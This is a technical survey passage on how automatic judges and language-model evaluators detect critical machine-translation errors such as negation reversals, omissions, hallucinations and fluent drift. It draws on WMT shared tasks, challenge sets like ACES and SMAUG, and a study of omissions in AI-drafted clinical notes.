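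Recent work suggests that language models represent negation in a form that a judge could use. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They averaged the difference between each model's internal vectors for the negative and positive versions of 150 short sentences that were otherwise identical. They then added or subtracted this average while the model translated other sentences. With English sources, adding it made Gemma 3 12B turn 99% of positive sentences into negative ones, and subtracting it turned 95% of negative sentences positive. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect. A simple classifier that read the vectors from the middle layers could also tell negative sentences from positive ones without a mistake. The sentences were short and the models were not QE models, but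 a multilingual network can evidently keep negation separate from the rest of a sentence's meaning, though whether a judge uses that signal depends on its training.

### Negation in the systems of 2018 and 2019

Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, asked whether translation systems had particular trouble with negation. They compared human scores for sentences with and without negation in the English, using data from the 2018 and 2019 competitions, which covered 17 translation directions. They identified negations with a program that recognises words such as "never" and "nobody", as well as prefixes and suffixes, as in "impossible" and "fearless".

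The best English-to-Turkish system scored 66% lower on sentences with negation than on all sentences, and the best Lithuanian-to-English system scored 60% lower. The best Finnish-to-English system, however, scored 46% higher. These percentages can make small differences look large, because the competitions express scores as distances from each rater's average, and many systems are close to zero on that scale. The largest drop in the study, 69% from Turkish into English, was from 0.045 to 0.014, or about three hundredths of a standard deviation. From English into Turkish, the score fell from 0.277 to 0.094, a much larger loss.

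In one of the paper's examples, a Turkish sentence advised people not to run for public office if they can't take criticism from voters. The best system of 2018 translated it to mean that people who can't take criticism are "a candidate for state duty". In a Lithuanian report, a lawyer asked a court to overturn a verdict of not guilty, but in the translation the lawyer asked it to lift the conviction. A check that only counts negative words would miss the second error, because the original meaning depends on how "not guilty" combines with "reversal". In other cases the system negated the wrong part of the sentence, or kept the negation but mistranslated what it applied to.

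Hossain and colleagues also found that negation is scarce in test data. Between 9.6% and 20% of the competition's source sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 29% of sentences in online reviews. A system or judge could therefore handle negation badly without losing much of its average score.

### The 2021 task on critical errors

WMT, the yearly conference whose competitions supply much of this field's data, set a task in 2021 only on critical errors. Specia, Blain and colleagues describe it in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*. Systems read a source sentence and its translation, then labelled the translation ERR if it contained a critical error and NOT otherwise. The task covered five kinds of critical error.

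| Category | What counts as a critical error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Hate, violence or profanity that appears in only one of the two texts, or that the system mistranslates |
| Health and safety | A risk that the translation introduces or removes |
| Names | A name that the system adds, drops or garbles |
| Sentiment and negation | A statement that becomes its opposite, or much stronger or weaker |
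| Numbers | A wrong, missing or added number, date, time or unit |

Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation* that an error in any category could arise because the system mistranslates the critical content, deletes it, or invents it. The labels reflect the severity of an error's consequences, regardless of how much of the sentence is wrong, so a lost "not" counts as much as a sentence of nonsense.

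The organisers scored systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which guessing scores 0. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies between language versions of operator manuals for farm machinery, reports that the best English–German system reached only 0.55.

WMT ran a second task in 2022 with different texts and labels. Systems ranked the translations, and the organisers counted the lowest-ranked 5.5% as flagged, matching the share of faulty English–German translations in the development data. One published baseline had an MCC of 0.11 and found 16% of the faulty translations, compared with the 5.5% that random flagging would have found. The other had an MCC of 0.89 and found 90%. The weaker baseline was presumably the one for participants who could not train on labelled critical errors. If so, it learned almost nothing about these errors from ordinary quality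 scores, while training on labelled examples was enough to solve most of the task.

### How a contrastive challenge set works

Critical errors are rare, so anyone who wants to test judges on one particular kind has to collect or construct examples. A contrastive challenge set consists of source sentences that each come with two translations, a good one and one that contains the error. The judge scores both, and passes if it gives the good translation the higher score. Researchers summarise the results as

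*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

where *C* is the number of pairs the judge gets right and *D* the number it gets wrong. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs, *τ* is 0.6. Guessing gives 0, and a judge that always prefers the faulty translation gets −1.

Ranking a sound translation above a faulty one is easier than detecting the fault, just as choosing a replacement for a hallucination was, because both translations have the same source. The judge passes even if it scores them 0.81 and 0.80. A perfect result on such a test doesn't guarantee that any threshold separates faulty translations from sound ones, but a judge that fails the test cannot be a good detector of that error.

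### ACES

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) assembled the broadest set of this kind, *ACES*, with 36,476 examples of 68 phenomena in 146 language pairs. To make the omission and addition examples, they deleted a phrase from the source, such as "to interesting cities on the Danube" from a sentence about a cruise, and had a system translate both versions. The shorter translation has an omission when paired with the full source, and the longer one has an addition when paired with the shortened source.

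The table shows *τ* converted into the share of pairs in which a reference-free judge preferred the good translation. The last column is an average over several kinds of error that ACES groups under hallucination, mainly wrong dates, numbers, names and units.

| Judge | Omissions | Additions | Wrong names, numbers and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| HWTSC-TLM (output-only) | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| COMET-QE | 70% | 23% | 65% |
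| CometKiwi | 91% | 68% | 75% |
| UniTE-src | 96% | 64% | 73% |
| KG-BERTScore | 91% | 89% | 69% |

COMET-QE does moderately well on omissions but badly on additions, which suggests a bias toward longer translations. The two tests use the same sort of sentence pair, but the longer translation is correct in the omission test and wrong in the addition test. A judge that simply favors the longer version will therefore do well on omissions and badly on additions, by about the same margin. HWTSC-TLM, a language model that never receives the source, shows almost exactly this pattern. COMET-QE does receive the source, yet it shows the same pattern with an even stronger preference for the added phrase, which is consistent with its failure on the German–English hallucinations. CometKiwi is clearly better than chance on both tests, although it still scores the translation with invented content higher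 in about a third of the pairs.

A judge that sees only the translation gets 65% of the pairs in the last column right, so many of the planted errors must make the sentence look odd in its own language. Only accuracy above 65% is evidence that a judge compares the translation with the source.

ACES does not report a separate result for negation. Its nearest examples replace a verb or noun with its opposite ("I loved every bit of school" for "I hated every bit of school") or pair a sentence with a similar one that contradicts it, and the published averages combine these with other phenomena. ACES does isolate the effect of one small word, "since", which can mean "because" or "from the time that". German and French distinguish the two. Amrhein and colleagues gave judges a source with one of these meanings and two English translations, each spelling out a different meaning. There were 106 examples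 for each meaning.

COMET-QE preferred "from the time" in 105 of the 106 cases where it was right, and in all 106 cases where it was wrong. Testing only the first group would have made the judge look nearly perfect. CometKiwi got 103 of the first group right but only 40 of the second, so it also leaned towards "from the time", although the source sometimes changed its choice. Negation tests carry the same risk, because a judge that favours positive sentences or negative warnings may pass a test that only removes negations and fail one that only inserts them, or the reverse.

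No judge was best at everything. KG-BERTScore, the strongest on additions, often scored an untranslated copy of the source higher than a real translation, because the copy has the same vector as the source. Amrhein and colleagues recommend combining judges with different strengths.

### Planted errors in names, numbers and negation

Alves and colleagues wrote SMAUG, a program that inserts a single critical error into a correct sentence. To reverse a sentence's meaning, it hides a verb and its auxiliaries and uses a language model to fill the gap with a negated version, so that "John was seeing a movie with Bob" becomes "John was not seeing a movie with Bob." A second model then checks that the new sentence contradicts the old one. To change a name or number, SMAUG hides the original and uses a language model to generate another that fits the context. It can also insert content or delete a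 phrase.

The researchers planted errors in human reference translations and used machine translations of the same sources as the good versions. They checked the examples by hand and kept about 50 for each kind of error and language pair, including 98 negations from Portuguese and Spanish into English. Fluency is a misleading clue in this test because a person wrote the faulty sentence, apart from the planted error, and a machine produced the good one.

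The baseline judges mostly scored the faulty sentence higher than the correct one. Those trained on human scores, such as COMET and COMET-QE, did better on reversed, added and deleted content, but they also did poorly on names and numbers. The reference-free judges that teams entered in 2022 did much better. Several had very high *τ* for every kind of error, and KG-BERTScore was almost perfect. Only HWTSC-TLM did poorly, as expected of a judge that does not use the source text.

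Reference-free judges, which had only the source, even beat judges that had a reference. The faulty sentence was the reference with one detail changed, so a judge that looked for overlap with the reference was bound to score it highly.

Names and numbers remained the weakest categories for both groups, probably because the program chose replacements that suit the sentence. "Mike saw a movie with Bob" is as natural as "John saw a movie with Bob", and "Mike" and "John" have similar vectors because people use them in similar ways. The weakness also affects translations when a judge chooses them. Alves and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Amrhein and Sennrich used COMET to pick the best of many candidate translations. COMET's picks contained more wrong names and numbers than those of the much simpler chrF.

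These results seem to contradict other findings on negation. In the 2021 competition for judges, most had trouble with a set of reversed meanings, and Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues found in *Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021) that QE models recognised many planted errors but had difficulty with reversals. The judges had improved by 2022, which explains part of the difference. The test material also differed, since the competition's set came from real errors by translation systems, which may be subtler than a planted "not".

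Alves and colleagues also measured how far apart the two scores were when a judge ranked a pair correctly. Judges that were right more often also left a bigger gap, with a correlation of 0.89 across judges and language pairs. But a score threshold could catch the errors only if the gap also exceeded the ordinary variation in scores between sound translations of different sentences, and they did not compare the two.

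### Human readers and highlighted differences

People miss negation errors too, even when they can read both languages. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, tested whether highlighting the relevant words would help. Their method uses a model that judges whether two sentences in different languages differ in meaning. It removes matching phrases from both sentences, one pair at a time, and finds the pair whose removal leaves the text that the model rates as most alike. It highlights that pair because it best explains the difference. In the warning about alcohol, it would ideally highlight *nicht … einnehmen* in the German and "take" in the English.

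Readers who saw the highlights found more of the critical errors than readers who had only the two texts. A reviewer can infer from a judge's score of 0.94 that the translation is probably fine, while a highlighted verb shows the reviewer where to look. But highlights can only help with errors that the underlying model detects, and readers who rely on them may read the unmarked words less carefully.

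### Questions about the source

A person who speaks only the source language cannot use highlights in the translation. For that situation Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) designed *AskQE*, which checks a translation in four steps:

1. A language model writes questions that the source answers, guided by a list of facts that follow from it.
2. A second system translates the output back into the source language.
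3. The language model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
4. The program compares the two answers, and a mismatch points to a possible error.

For the warning about alcohol, one question might be whether patients may drink alcohol with the medicine. The answer is "no" according to the source and "yes" according to the back-translation of the reversed warning. The full sentences differ by only one word in eight, but the answers differ entirely, which removes the main obstacle for a judge based on similarity. The user also gets a question in their own language with two conflicting answers, which is more useful than a score.

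The researchers developed the method on planted errors in translations about COVID-19 and then tested it on real errors in biomedical texts. In that test, it agreed with human ratings more closely than the QE models they compared it with, and was better at deciding which translations to accept. The method has two obvious weaknesses. It misses a reversal unless one of the questions concerns the reversed statement. The back-translation can also introduce an error that causes a false alarm, or smooth over an awkward passage and hide a real error.

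### Language models of different sizes as detectors

In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra and colleagues studied how a model's size and training affect its detection of critical errors. They compared ordinary encoders with language models on English–German translations from the 2021 and 2022 WMT tasks and from SynCED-EnDe, the balanced set with errors that GPT-4o planted. The table gives some of their results as MCC.

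| Model | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, a trained encoder | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

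Larger models generally do better when given only instructions, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.23 on the 2022 data, no better than the 20-billion-parameter version's 0.24. Training matters more than size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama overtook GPT-4o on the WMT sets after further training on labelled pairs. XLM-R, the type of encoder inside COMET, also did very well on the 2022 data, so COMET's difficulties with critical errors do not come from its encoder alone.

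Results on planted errors are a poor guide to results on other errors. Several models score close to perfect on SynCED-EnDe but are mediocre on the 2021 data. The planted errors must be easy to spot, because Llama 3.3 70B did as well as GPT-4o, which had planted them and so might have had an advantage. The 2021 errors are subtler and their labels are noisier. The best score on the 2021 data is 0.51, below the 0.55 that won the competition five years earlier, although the two scores come from different portions of the data.

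The 2021 and 2022 columns also show that training on critical errors only partly carries over to other data. Performance rose most on the 2022 set, which supplied most of the training pairs. So a detector for medicine labels would probably need training examples of errors in medicine labels.

An MCC of 0.55 does not show whether GPT-4o missed errors or flagged too many sound translations. For the 2022 data, Chopra and colleagues give F1 for both labels, which makes it possible to estimate both kinds of error from the set's 951 faulty and 16,329 sound translations. These figures fit only a narrow range of outcomes, in which GPT-4o caught about 95% or more of the faulty translations and wrongly flagged roughly 1,700 sound ones, or about 10%. Around a third of its flags were right.

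| Model on WMT 2022 | Faulty translations flagged | Sound translations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | nearly all | about 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | about 90% | about 16% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 95% or more | about 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training | at least 82% | at most about 1% |

These language models found nearly all of the serious errors, but they also raised so many false alarms that the real errors were hard to pick out. Training helped by teaching the model which translations not to flag. The instructions may have contributed to the false alarms, because the models were told to flag any major shift, omission or inaccuracy, which covers more than the critical errors in the labels.

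Instructions can also make a model report too few errors. The researchers wrote a stricter version for the GPT-OSS models that listed the five categories of the 2021 task and told the model to choose NOT when uncertain. On the 2021 data, this cut the larger model's F1 for faulty translations from 0.55 to 0.17 because it almost stopped reporting errors. A similar instruction improved GPT-4o's results on the 2021 data but worsened them on the 2022 data. An instruction for doubtful cases therefore works like a threshold, which users have to set by testing on their own texts.

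*How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 350 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which can run on a phone or laptop without sending private text elsewhere. Models with fewer than 600 million parameters remained usable when the instructions included a few examples, but they missed too many errors in names and numbers, the same two categories in which the judges of 2022 did worst. *INVAR-Agri* notes that detectors built from fixed rules, which don't need a language model, find wrong numbers and units with high precision.

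### How rare negation flips have become

Translation systems have improved along with the judges. Nguyen and colleagues tested how often their six models keep a negation, using 216 sentences from a standard test set in positive and negative versions. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, decided whether the main clause of each translation was negated. Every model preserved the original polarity at least 97% of the time when translating from English and at least 93% when translating into English. The models did only slightly worse on negative sentences than on positive ones. All six are small by present standards, so the strongest systems may well do better.

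If 10% to 20% of English sentences contain a negation, as in the competition data, and a system gets at most 3% of those wrong, then a rough upper limit is 3 to 6 faulty negations per 1,000 translated sentences. At the lower figure, a detector with GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on the 2022 data would flag about 100 sound translations per 1,000 to find 3 flips. The trained GPT-4o-mini would flag at most about 12.

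A rule that looks for missing negative words would not solve this. Nguyen and colleagues applied such a rule to a simpler set of sentences and read the 49 translations from Chinese that it flagged. In 44 of them, the system had correctly expressed the negation in another way, such as "unclear" for "not clear".

The true rate of serious reversals could be higher than the calculation suggests. The test sentences contain only plain verbal negation, and a language model had filtered out any that sounded strained or ambiguous. None tests a case like the Lithuanian lawyer's request to reverse a verdict of not guilty, where a system can keep a negative idea in the sentence and still report the opposite of what happened. GPT-5.6-Terra's verdicts are also imperfect. In a related task in the same study, people disagreed with it in about 6% of cases, more than the error rate it measured for translation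 from English.

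## How the 2025 and 2026 translation evaluation campaigns tested judges

Tests with planted errors show whether a judge detects one particular mistake, but not how well it scores an ordinary mix of good and bad translations. The largest regular test on such a mix takes place at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Each year, teams enter systems to translate the same texts, and people rate a selection of the translations. Other teams enter judges, which score the same translations without access to the human ratings. The organisers rank the judges by how well their scores agree with those ratings.

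Lavie and colleagues ran the 2025 campaign, which tested 48 judges on 16 language pairs. They used paragraph-length texts that a program had predicted would be hard to translate, and about 20 translation systems for each pair. For 14 of the pairs, raters marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect).

### How WMT measures agreement

WMT25 ranked judges separately on comparing whole translation systems and on comparing single translations. For whole systems it used soft pairwise accuracy, which is highest when a judge's scores separate two systems with the same statistical confidence as the human scores. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human scores gives one p-value, and the same test on the judge's scores gives another. The judge's score for that pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human scores give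 0.02 and the judge's give 0.30, the result is 0.72.

To test judges on single translations, the campaigns measured how often a judge agreed with the raters when comparing two translations of the same text. Like a contrastive challenge set, this measure cannot show whether any score threshold separates good translations from bad ones, and a detector needs such a threshold.

### What two missed hallucinations cost a judge

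Suppose people rate 1,000 translations, two of which are hallucinations that they score four standard deviations below the average. An automatic judge agrees perfectly with the raters on the other 998 but scores both hallucinations as average. The traditional measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation, *r*, which is 1 for a perfect judge.

If the human scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their squares average 1. The two hallucinations contribute 2 × 16 / 1,000 = 0.032 of that. By scoring them as average, the judge loses this amount both from what it shares with the raters and from the spread of its own scores, so

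*r* ≈ (1 − 0.032) / √(1 − 0.032) ≈ 0.984.

Missing every hallucination lowers the judge's correlation by 0.016 and its *r*², the share of variation it accounts for, by 0.032. A more realistic judge's correlation would drop from 0.50 to about 0.49.

WMT25 ranked judges with measures based on order instead of Pearson's correlation, which Lavie and colleagues note can be influenced too much by a few extreme scores. But hallucinations receive extreme scores, and counting pairs penalizes a judge even less for missing them. With 20 systems, 1,000 translations come from 50 texts, and each text gives 190 pairs, or 9,500 in all. If an otherwise perfect judge places each hallucination in the middle of its group instead of at the bottom, it gets about 19 pairs wrong in total, and its accuracy falls from 1 to 0.998.

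Such failures also barely affect comparisons of whole systems. If a system hallucinates twice in 1,000 translations, and each hallucination scores 0 instead of 80, its average falls by 0.16 points out of 100. In the 2025 data, GPT-4.1's average scores for two systems had to differ by 6.1 points before there was an 80% chance that people would also find a significant difference.

### Which judges led in 2025

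Language models were the best judges at ranking translation systems. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 without a reference translation, and TASER-Ref, a judge built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 0.846 with one. On single translations, much simpler judges that compare the output with a reference scored highest. YiSi-1, which compares word vectors, scored 0.558, and chrF, which counts shared character sequences, scored 0.554. GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 and Claude 4 scored 0.352.

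Lavie and colleagues did not expect the simple judges to do so well. They suggest possible causes, including the harder and longer texts and the wider range of languages, but say the result needs more analysis. Coarse scoring may explain part of the language models' weakness. Kocmi and Federmann had found that GPT-4 gave exactly 95 to most translations, and a judge that gives two translations the same score is wrong whenever the raters prefer one of them. GEMBA-v2, which combines ten judgments from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.533, higher than GPT-4.1 did with a single judgment.

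The simple judges also depend on good references. Their agreement on whole systems was about 0.15 lower for the language pairs with poor references than for those with excellent ones. In everyday use there is no reference, so we can learn little from their success about how to monitor a translation system.

Some of the translation systems had been trained to score well on automatic judges, which distorted the results. When the organisers excluded systems that might have been trained this way, COMET's score for ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and the output-only sentinel's rose more, from 0.572 to 0.684. Training against one judge seems to produce text that judges score too highly, even judges of a different design.

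### Catastrophic translations

Lavie and colleagues also directly tested whether judges could detect catastrophic translations, those that people had scored below 10 out of 100. They used six language pairs with a notable share of these translations, and set each judge's threshold to the value that gave it the highest F1 for detecting them. This makes the judges look better than they would in practice, because a real user has to choose a threshold without knowing which translations are catastrophic.

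The table compares their scores on this test, averaged over the six pairs, with their scores in the two rankings.

| Judge | Ranking systems | Ranking single translations | Detecting catastrophes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | 48% |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 44% |
| YiSi-1 (uses a reference) | 0.791 | 0.558 | 40% |
| Output-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.494 | 39% |
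| chrF (uses a reference) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 33% |
| TASER-No-Ref | 0.833 | 0.499 | 33% |
| Second human rater | – | – | 58% |

A judge's ranking is a poor guide to how well it detects catastrophes. Claude 4 was among the worst judges of single translations but the best at detecting catastrophes, while chrF ranked second at judging single translations and near the bottom at detecting catastrophes. TASER-No-Ref, one of the best at ranking systems, was worse at detecting catastrophes than a judge that never sees the source.

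Most of these catastrophes were not hallucinations. Some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. A judge that accepted the Latin script assessed the meaning correctly but missed that the translation had violated the instructions. On Serbian, GPT-4.1 reached 74% and TASER-No-Ref 23%, compared with 86% for the second rater.

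A judge can also get a high F1 without being able to tell catastrophic translations from acceptable ones. On Egyptian Arabic, many judges scored 76%, but so did a sentinel that sees only the source and cannot tell one translation of a text from another. About 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations were catastrophic, so flagging all of them gives roughly the same F1. On Russian, the second rater reached only 13%, no better than the source-only sentinel, which suggests that people disagree about which Russian translations are catastrophic.

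### Fluent drift

WMT also invites researchers to build challenge sets, which every judge scores. Lavie and colleagues conclude from the 2025 sets that judges are susceptible to "fluent but semantically irrelevant content". The evidence is CoDrift, a set of 3,326 items that Tan and colleagues built in three language pairs. Each translation starts faithfully and then drifts into fluent text unrelated to the source. A language model wrote several versions for each source, varying the length of the drift and how close the drift stayed to the topic.

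The judges CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave such translations high scores. But the findings include no figures for individual judges, and the CoDrift paper they cite is not in WMT's list of the conference papers. The set therefore shows that judges can fail in this way, but not how often they do or which judge is safest.

The simple judge from the medicine example, which compares averaged word vectors, can miss drift. If a word-for-word translation of eight words continues with eight irrelevant ones, its similarity to the source is 8 / √(8 × 16) = 0.71, higher than the 0.47 scored by the correct but freer translation. The faithful opening keeps the average close to the source even though the other half is irrelevant.

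### Near-nonsense and empty texts

Judges learn mostly from competent translations, so they may behave oddly on very bad ones. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested this in *MSLC25* with six Japanese–Chinese translation systems of increasing quality, which they made by saving a model at different stages of training. The earliest version produced repetitive nonsense that even someone who knows no Chinese could recognise.

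UvA-MT, a reference-free judge, rated this version about as highly as the strong systems in the competition. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 also had some trouble ordering the worst systems. UvA-MT's score is the average probability that a language model, Gemma 3 12B, gives to the words of the translation. Repetition probably explains its mistake, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Log-probability had the same weakness on the repetitive German–English hallucinations.

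Knowles and colleagues then paired an empty source with Chinese text: ten punctuation marks, ten words, ten phrases and ten longer passages. Any output for an empty source is invented, so a judge should give it the lowest score. The judge mr7.2.1, a prompted language model, gave all of them 0. UvA-MT and Polycand-2, a relative of COMET, gave higher scores to longer texts, and some of the passages scored near the middle of the range for real translations.

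They also tried the reverse, an empty translation of a real source. UvA-MT now correctly gave very low scores, but mr7.2.1 scored some empty translations of whole passages in the top half of its range. UvA-MT could therefore miss complete invention while recognising complete omission, and mr7.2.1 had the opposite problem. With only 40 items and one language pair, the test can reveal such faults but not measure how common they are.

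Similar faults appeared in the previous year's version of the set. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that COMET-22 and MetricX-24 sometimes gave high scores to nonsense or to copies of the source, whereas the paper's judge, which writes out its reasoning before scoring, gave empty translations scores near zero and marked copies down sharply.

Judges can also overlook whether the output is in the right language. In a Japanese-to-Chinese translation task, Knowles and colleagues compared 18 outputs written entirely in English with outputs that mixed English and Chinese. CometKiwi and UvA-MT each preferred the English output in 17 of the 18 cases. The English carried the full meaning, so a judge that compares only meaning has no basis for rejecting it.

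### Marking the errors

Another part of WMT25 tested whether judges could locate errors, which a score alone doesn't show. Judges had to mark the faulty characters in each translation and label each error minor or major. The organisers compared these marks with a human rater's, character by character, and gave half credit when a judge marked the right place but chose the wrong severity.

The best judge, Google's GemSpanEval, averaged an F1 of 13.5%, using reference translations where they existed. AIP, the best reference-free entry among the teams' main submissions, averaged 11.6%. A second human rater scored much higher, averaging 47.5% according to Lavie and colleagues, although their figures for the 14 separate language pairs average 40%.

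Part of the gap comes from translations that were wrong throughout, where people agree easily. For English into Japanese or Chinese, where errors were small and scattered, the second rater reached only 12%. If two careful people mark such different characters, a judge's low score for these languages is weak evidence that it missed anything important.

English into Maasai is more revealing, because raters often marked whole passages as wrong, frequently for hallucination. The second rater's recall was 92%, and the best judge's was 39%. The judges had no references for Maasai and had probably seen little Maasai text in training, so their low recall may reflect the unfamiliar language as well as the rare errors.

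### How many severe errors judges find

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model judges, separates severe errors from the rest. It uses 600 English–Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 campaigns, each marked by three professional linguists. The linguists graded errors from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counted as severe. Two linguists' marks served as the standard for the judges, and the third's were scored the same way to show how well a human expert does.

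| Who marked the errors | Severe errors found | Severe flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own raters | 27% | 63% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 with five standard prompts | 45–50% | 46–59% |
| Non-expert raters, one translation at a time | 50% | 57% |
| Non-expert raters, two side by side | 56% | 63% |
| Professional linguist | 65% | 65% |
| ORBIT, one call to GPT-5.4 | 75% | 64% |
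| ORBIT, three models combined | 82% | 71% |

With standard prompts, a strong language model missed half or slightly more of the severe errors. It did worse on minor errors, finding only 24% to 28% of all errors. ORBIT, the judge that Popov and colleagues designed, found more of the severe errors than the professional linguist did, at about a twentieth of the cost.

ORBIT's instructions follow the linguists' guidelines and include examples that several experts had agreed on. The quality of the examples mattered, because in tests with GPT-5.2, examples from WMT's annotations made the judge slightly worse overall than no examples. The researchers chose ORBIT's design by comparing options on the same English–Russian data, which probably inflates its results somewhat, though several of the choices also helped in other languages.

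If WMT's own raters marked only about a quarter of the severe errors that experts see, then a judge's correct mark on an error they missed counts as a false alarm. Some of the judges' poor precision in WMT25 may therefore be due to the raters' omissions.

### Errors with nothing to mark

If a translation of "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" omits "on Thursday", every remaining word is correct, so there is nothing in the output to mark. In 2025, AIP tried to solve this by inserting a zero-length mark where content was missing. But the score counted characters, so a zero-length mark could not receive credit.

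For 2026 the organisers gave omissions a separate field. Under the rules of WMT (2026), a judge marks errors in the translation as before and also reports omissions as absent, minor or major. The field has one value for a passage of several sentences, so it can show that something is missing but not what is missing or how many omissions there are. The rules specify how to score marked errors but not whether a correct omission report counts.

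Omissions are hard for language models to identify, even when the models have a place to report them. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with human annotators on translations from the 2023 campaign. For omissions, two humans agreed with an F1 of 0.36. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close at 0.30, but the other three models scored between 0.06 and 0.15.

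The models did much better on major errors as a whole. Three of the four scored 0.41 to 0.43, against 0.45 between humans, while all four were far behind humans on minor errors. This counts against a general claim that judges miss the worst errors. However, every model scored 0 on "non-translation", the category annotators use when the output is too far from the source for them to pick out separate errors. Humans scored only 0.17 on it, and a model that called the same text a mistranslation would also get 0, so the models may have detected the problem and labeled it differently.

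WMT26 also changed how much each error counts, so a short but serious error now affects the result more. Suppose a translation contains a minor error, a clumsy passage of 95 characters, and a major one, a wrong dose of 5 characters, and a judge marks only the clumsy passage. Under the 2025 rules, the judge's recall is 95 out of 100 characters, or 95%. The 2026 rules count errors instead of characters, with a weight of 1 for a major error and 0.25 for a minor one, so the judge's recall is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%.

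The human ratings and references also changed in 2026. Raters now compare translations of the same text, a method that helped the non-expert raters in the English–Russian study find more severe errors. According to WMT (2026), the references are corrected machine translations or automatically generated text, not new human translations. If the person correcting a translation overlooks an omission, the reference will have the same gap, and a judge that relies on the reference will miss it.

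### Finding translations without errors

A company that translates a lot of text may want to know which translations it can publish unchecked. WMT (2026) introduced a task for this, in which judges must label each passage as error-free or not without using a reference translation. A passage counts as error-free if the human rater gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors.

The organisers rank judges on this task by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), because one label is probably more common than the other. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 passages as follows.

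| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really error-free | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Really contains errors | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The MCC multiplies the two correct counts, subtracts the product of the two wrong counts, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

(120 × 770 − 30 × 80) / √(150 × 850 × 200 × 800) = 0.63.

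WMT's baselines include COMET-QE with a threshold and a judge that rejects everything, whose MCC is 0 by convention.

Human labels may be the weak point in the task of identifying error-free passages. In the 2023 data that Almaghout and colleagues used, two annotators agreed on which passages were error-free with an F1 of only 0.10, and the best model reached 0.15. Nearly every long passage contains something that one reader would mark as an error and another would not.

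The MCC also does not measure how serious the errors are. It would be 0.63 whether the 30 faulty passages that the judge approved contained misplaced commas or reversed medical warnings. For a company that publishes approved passages without reading them, the share of those 30 with a major error matters more than the MCC. The organisers could calculate that share from the severity labels that their raters already provide, but they announced only the MCC, precision and recall as measures.

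## Language-model judges and missing facts in clinical notes

An AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note for the patient's record. The transcript is the source, and the note is an output that other clinicians will rely on. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, reports that AI-drafted notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them to other notes. It also warns that these fluent notes can contain omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

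Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether language-model judges notice when a clinical note omits something established in the consultation. Their judges read both the transcript and the note, whereas output-only judges see only the note. The study comes from Composo, which sells evaluation tools. One of the judges runs in Composo's product, and the paper recommends a method that the researchers designed themselves, although they released their prompts and benchmark. Omissions matter because human reviewers in three earlier audits found that they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-drafted notes.

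### Why clinicians' notes could not be the answer key

Two public collections pair recorded or simulated consultations with notes that clinicians wrote. The obvious way to test an AI-drafted note is to count what it lacks compared with the clinician's note, which assumes that the clinician's note is correct. Before relying on the clinicians' notes, Fox and colleagues had language models compare 98 of them with their transcripts and told the models to accept any valid paraphrase. Every note had discrepancies that mattered, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some notes turned a doctor's guess into a certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

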